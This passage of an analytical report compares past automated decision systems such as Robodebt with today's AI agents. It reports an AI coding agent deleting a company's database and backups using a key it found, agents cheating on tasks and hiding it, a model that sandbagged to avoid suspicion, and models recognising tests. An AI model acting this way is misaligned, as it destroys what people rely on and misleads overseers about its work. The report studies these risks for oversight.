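Appeals brought in new evidence and often exposed the error. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that many tribunal decisions in Australia rejected averaging, but the scheme continued. Each ruling applied only to one person's debt, so the rule stayed in place for everyone else, including people who did not appeal, perhaps because they had never seen the letter.

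Ackoff's inventory error lasted because nobody had looked for it. Officials knew about the main objection to Robodebt from the start, but the scheme promised large savings, and some officials hid the problem from people who could have stopped it. Better checking of individual debts would not have fixed that. The inquiry recommended publishing the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. An expert could have found the flaw in Robodebt's rule by reading it, without seeing any cases. Publication would have helped less in 1987, when traders already understood the insurers' strategy and used that knowledge to sell before them.

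When many people rely on the same wrong rule, they all make the same mistake at once, but the damage can also be easier to repair. Because one formula had produced all the averaged debts, the Australian government could identify them as a group, and in 2020 it decided to reduce them to zero. If hundreds of officers had each made their own mistakes, someone would have had to reopen every file. But cancelling the debts could not undo the distress they had caused, and investors who sold at the bottom in 1987 had no similar remedy.

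### An AI agent deletes a database

In April 2026 the AI coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus model, deleted the main database of a startup called PocketOS. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an access key in the company's code during a routine task. It used the key to reach the live database, then deleted it and its backups. Both Smith and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, report that the deletion took nine seconds. These sources are a blog post and a news report, so the details are less certain than those in the official inquiries.

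As in Michigan and Australia, the machine's decision took effect before anyone with the power to stop it had examined it. But the agent came up with the step of deleting the database on its own. Nobody at PocketOS had written a rule telling it to, so an expert could not have found the fault by reading the company's procedures. The damage was also confined to one company and its customers, and missing data is much easier to notice than a false debt.

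Review just before the deletion might have worked better than in the other cases. A programmer could have seen the danger by reading the command carefully, without needing payslips or other funds' trading plans. PocketOS could also have prevented the deletion by keeping the key where the agent could not find it. Restricting access would not have helped with MiDAS or Robodebt, because those systems did what their owners had authorised.

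## How do AI agents differ from the earlier systems?

The inventory program that Ackoff investigated could order too many parts, but it could not have deleted a database, because nobody had written a procedure for that. The agent at PocketOS needed no such procedure to delete one. Some lessons from the earlier systems depend on this difference, while others depend on the people around the machine and would hold for almost any technology.

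### Work without a written procedure

In the 1970s and 1980s, an analyst who wanted to automate a decision usually had to find out how people made it and turn that into a formula or rules. Instead of modelling each decision separately, AI companies first train a model to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

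Earlier systems also learned from data. Lenders calculated credit scores from past borrowers' repayments, and Bowman fitted his production rule to managers' previous decisions, but each of those models did only one job. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) draw a similar contrast between the electronic calculator and general-purpose models. The calculator replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the new jobs they moved on to, whereas a general-purpose model might be able to.

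Mazeika and colleagues gave agents 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Professionals had already completed them, with a median time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. Three people compared each agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for the model of that name, released in November 2026. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%. The test leaves out projects that require dealing with the client or working in a team, and managers spend much of their time on both.

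Gorry and Scott Morton expected a decision to pass to machines once people understood it. That expectation is a much weaker guide now, because a model can do work that people understand no better than before. The trouble companies had extracting rules from specialists and keeping those rules up to date also matters less. But an expert could have found Robodebt's flaw by reading its rule, and a trained model has no such rule to read. People have to judge it mostly by its results, as Ackoff wanted them to judge every system.

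Judging results can be quick. The people who scored the freelance projects took 11.4 minutes on average. If an agent succeeds on a share p of projects, a professional would need T minutes for each, and checking takes c minutes, then trying the agent first saves time when

pT > c

For a project of 11.5 hours, or 690 minutes, an agent with a 2.5% success rate saves 17 minutes of work on average, barely more than the time needed to check its work. With a 41.3% success rate, it saves 285 minutes. These figures somewhat overstate the savings, because the judges could compare the agent's work with a professional's finished work, which a real client lacks, and because agents may do worse on longer projects. The calculation also assumes that the client never accepts bad work by mistake.

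### Errors over many steps

A reorder program does a calculation, issues an order and stops. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop, in which it plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. A long task can take hundreds of steps, so even a low error rate per step can make a mistake likely somewhere in the task.

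Suppose each step has a chance e of going wrong, and the agent catches and repairs a share d of its errors. If errors occur independently, the chance of completing n steps with no lasting error is

(1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of success is:

| Steps | No errors caught | Half caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
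| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 0.7% | 37% |

An agent can therefore take on much longer tasks even if it makes just as many mistakes, as long as it catches more of them. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues traced many failed projects to agents that could not check and fix their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building from several angles or playing a game. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 tests its own work as it goes. This is a sales claim, but if true, it would help explain the higher score.

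How many errors an agent can catch also depends on the kind of work. Reid and colleagues point out that software errors surface quickly because a program can test the result. Legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. In long-range planning, nobody has a correct answer to check the plan against, and early errors compound with every later step.

An agent preparing a sales forecast might open last year's price list by mistake at its third step. Its later calculations could all be correct except that they use the wrong prices. The totals would agree and the charts would match the tables, so a consistency check at step 80 would find nothing. Someone who compared a single price with the current list would see the mistake. This strengthens a lesson from Robodebt, that a reviewer may need information from outside the file. It also makes the timing of a review more important, since a check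 at step ten can stop the agent from doing the remaining steps with the wrong prices.

### The falling price of an answer

In the 1980s, expert systems cost so much that a company could justify buying one only for a frequent or expensive decision. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

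The cost of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter after two years. These estimates come from tests of mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye, who work with the research group Epoch AI, call such tests an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. Even a much slower decline would weaken the old lesson that automating a decision pays only if a company makes it constantly.

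Human review does not get cheaper in the same way. Suppose an agent does a task for $10, and an employee then spends ten minutes checking it, which costs another $10. If the agent's cost falls 13-fold in a year, the total falls from $20 to $10.77, and checking makes up 93% of it. A second such year only reduces the total to $10.06, so a manager who wants to save much more has to spend less on checking. Cheaper AI therefore increases the pressure to rubber-stamp its work, although it also makes machine review affordable.

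### Suppliers that can change the system

A company that bought an expert system in the 1980s could keep running the same version for years. Most companies now reach the leading models over the internet, so the supplier can change or withdraw a model while they are using it. According to its own notices, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5, later restored it, and changed the model's biology safeguards after release. The notices also say that Fable 5.2's safeguards pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models.

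Anthropic announced these changes, but Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, warns that suppliers can also change a model's behaviour, price or handling of data without telling customers. A company may then be relying on an error rate measured on an earlier version. It could check a fresh sample of 500 finished cases after each change it knows about, and at regular intervals in case there are others. If the error rate was 2% and has not changed, the sample should contain about ten errors, though the number will usually vary between 4 and 16 by chance. Twenty errors would strongly suggest that the rate had risen, but a sample this size would not reveal a small rise.

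Remote changes also help customers, because a supplier can correct a fault for all of them at once. Many of Du Pont's expert systems depended on the one employee who had built them, so the old lesson about maintenance applies less to agents. AccComp's experience becomes more relevant, however. That firm chose when to drop its software, whereas a company whose supplier suspends a model may have no time to prepare. Such a company has more reason to keep some staff in practice or arrange a second supplier.

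### Explanations that may not match

Some expert systems could explain a recommendation by listing the rules they had applied. The list was often tedious, but it recorded how the program had reached its answer. An AI model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and the explanation may not describe the calculation behind the answer.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, report that a model's written reasoning often does not clearly match what it then does. They cite Anthropic's work on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, during training. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was representing a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even when neither the instructions nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

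Asking a model afterwards what it did is not reliable either. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it evaluated tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tests. The models often failed to admit it when questioned.

Written reasoning can still expose a problem. In another case that Højmark and colleagues cite, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Reasoning like this is strong evidence of a problem, but harmless-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

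People's accounts of themselves can be just as misleading. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning wrote afterwards that the warning alone did not justify doing so. So a company should test what its agents do instead of asking them, just as it should with its reviewers. Fluent explanations may also remove a useful check. Marshall Fisher's managers refused advice they could not understand, but a manager today can easily get a plausible reason for almost any recommendation. A reference to the contract clause or sales record behind the advice is more useful, because the manager can look it up.

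### Agents that cheat

Ackoff's inventory program did the wrong thing, but it did exactly what someone had programmed it to do. An agent can also defeat the purpose of a task while earning a good score or appearing to finish it. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and it has no close precedent in decision support systems.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of them. An agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted one of 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Some of the rates below come from Gray Swan's tracker and the rest from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*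 (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Over 10,000 tasks like these, the best model would cheat about 80 times and the worst about 6,280 times. The rates in a company's own work could be quite different, since many tasks offer no tempting shortcut. The differences between models are more informative and make the choice of supplier important. InternetUA also reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. A company can run an open model on its own computers, where no supplier can change it, but it may have to accept more cheating.

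AISI warns that cheating could mislead users when they cannot easily verify success. In the deleted-file example, someone who checked only the free space would have approved the work. This strengthens Argyris's point that a system can meet its measured target while the organisation's real objective suffers. The department store's two managers had the same fault, so companies have seen it in people before.

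### What training rewards

Cheating rates show how often agents cheat, but not why. A model that follows its developer's wishes will behave the same as one that follows its grader whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

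The researchers subtracted the second copy's rate of broken promises from the first copy's. If a model followed the leaders, the result would be negative, because it would keep its promises when they preferred honesty. If it followed the grader, the result would be positive. They tried this on two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in its training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
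|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

More reinforcement learning seems to have made the model follow the grader more closely. The method looks sound, since it identified the right party when the researchers tried it on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular one. But the o3 versions had received no safety training, and the tests mostly involved coding. The result therefore shows what this kind of training can produce, but is only weak evidence of how often the models companies buy behave this way.

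The evidence from earlier systems rests on the assumption that a program will behave in use as it did in testing. A company could test a reorder program on last year's figures and count on the same behaviour tomorrow. That assumption is weaker for AI agents, because a model that responds to what a grader rewards may behave well whenever it can recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that identified their setup as a test and adjusted their answers. Planted errors and spot checks are still worth using, but they need to look like ordinary work.

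Outside experts have also found it hard to rule out more serious problems. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning behaviour or aims that differ from what a model's developers intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

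The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In November, METR published a review of a different section, for which it had much more access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged the catastrophic risk to be low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

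If limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models improve. In stock control, by contrast, a better formula was safer. Gray Swan's results give some reason for optimism, since some of the most capable models cheated least. But those results can't be conclusive, because a more capable model may also be better at recognising a test.

### A theory of delegation

Researchers who studied information systems had usually assumed that a person uses a system as a passive tool. In 2021 Aaron Baird and Likoebe Maruping argued that this no longer fitted systems that could take responsibility for ambiguous tasks. They proposed studying delegation, in which a person and a system transfer rights and responsibilities to each other. UNIL's *DESI SEMINAR ON ZOOM*, a notice for a talk by Maruping, summarises the framework as three attributes of the person and the system, and three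 mechanisms by which they divide the work. A company that is considering an agent for its purchasing could turn these into questions:

| Part of the theory | Question about purchasing |
|---|---|
| **Endowments** | What can the agent and the buyer each do, and what can each see? |
| **Preferences** | What is each of them working towards? |
| **Roles** | Who proposes an order, and who is responsible for it? |
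| **Appraisal** | Is the agent suitable for this task? |
| **Distribution** | Which rights and duties should pass to the agent? |
| **Coordination** | How will the two share information and handle exceptions? |

The theory allows people and machines to delegate to each other, which the old choice between automating and supporting tends to obscure. *Transition to Human-AI Work* (Ruissalo, 2024) draws on the theory to study a large Finnish accounting company, based on 66 interviews over two years. Accountants there delegated routine invoices to an AI system, which predicted the account each invoice belonged to. When its confidence fell below a set level, the system delegated the invoice back by listing it for an accountant to check or correct. Accountants could also switch the system on or off for each client, or for each of a client's suppliers.

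That arrangement resembles the loan systems of the 1980s and 1990s, so the theory partly renames an old practice. Its main addition is its attention to preferences. A reorder program had no preferences beyond the formula the company wrote. An agent's preferences come from training, and Højmark and colleagues' experiment suggests that even its developers may not know them. Under the theory, a company should ask what these preferences are, but the theory provides no way to find out. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* adds that people judge an agent partly by whether it stayed within the goals and permissions they authorised. By that standard, the agent that deleted another team's file to free up space failed, even though it freed the space.

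### How much of the old record still applies?

One possible reason to set the old record aside is that the earlier systems failed because of technical limits, many of which agents have overcome. Expert systems needed hundreds of hand-written rules and developers who stayed with the company. Nokia's CabCon could not design enough kinds of cable, and many early management models left out the things that managers could control.

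The pace of change also makes old evidence less useful. Gill could wait five years to see which expert systems lasted, but the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from six projects to 99 in 13 months. By the time researchers publish a field study of agents, companies will often have replaced the agents it describes. Agents can also optimize for a grader's approval at the expense of the task. No early system did this, so a company that prepared only for the problems of earlier systems would overlook it. This argument is convincing about what agents can do and how they fail technically.

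The opposing argument is that the worst failures often did not depend on any particular technology. Spinellis compares agents with two cases of delegation to people. At Barings Bank, Nick Leeson effectively controlled both the trading and the office that recorded it, and nobody was clearly responsible for supervising him. His hidden losses ruined the 230-year-old bank in 1995. The inquiry blamed managers for failing to understand the work, separate the duties or act on warnings. Boeing handed suppliers so much of the work on its 787 airliner that it became less able to see and fix problems at their source, and the programme finished nearly three years late. Letting an agent both make payments and write the only record of them would repeat the mistake made at Barings, however capable the agent was.

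Much of the record on computer systems shows people's incentives causing problems. Officials hid Robodebt's legal problem because the scheme promised savings. The Athens plant supplied poor data because accurate data would have exposed its delays. Reviewers skim when their managers reward speed. Anthropic's planted-command study gives no sign that people have become better at checking machines since the 1990s.

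The two arguments mostly concern different findings. Conclusions that researchers based on the limits of hand-written rules or weak computers largely no longer apply, but those based on tired reviewers, departmental rivalry or fear of blame should hold for as long as people fill those jobs. That could eventually change. An agent with direct access to the machines at Athens could have reported the delays without the staff's cooperation, and a company run largely by agents would have fewer departments to defend. But few companies are near that point, and people still control most of the budgets, records and approvals that the earlier studies described.
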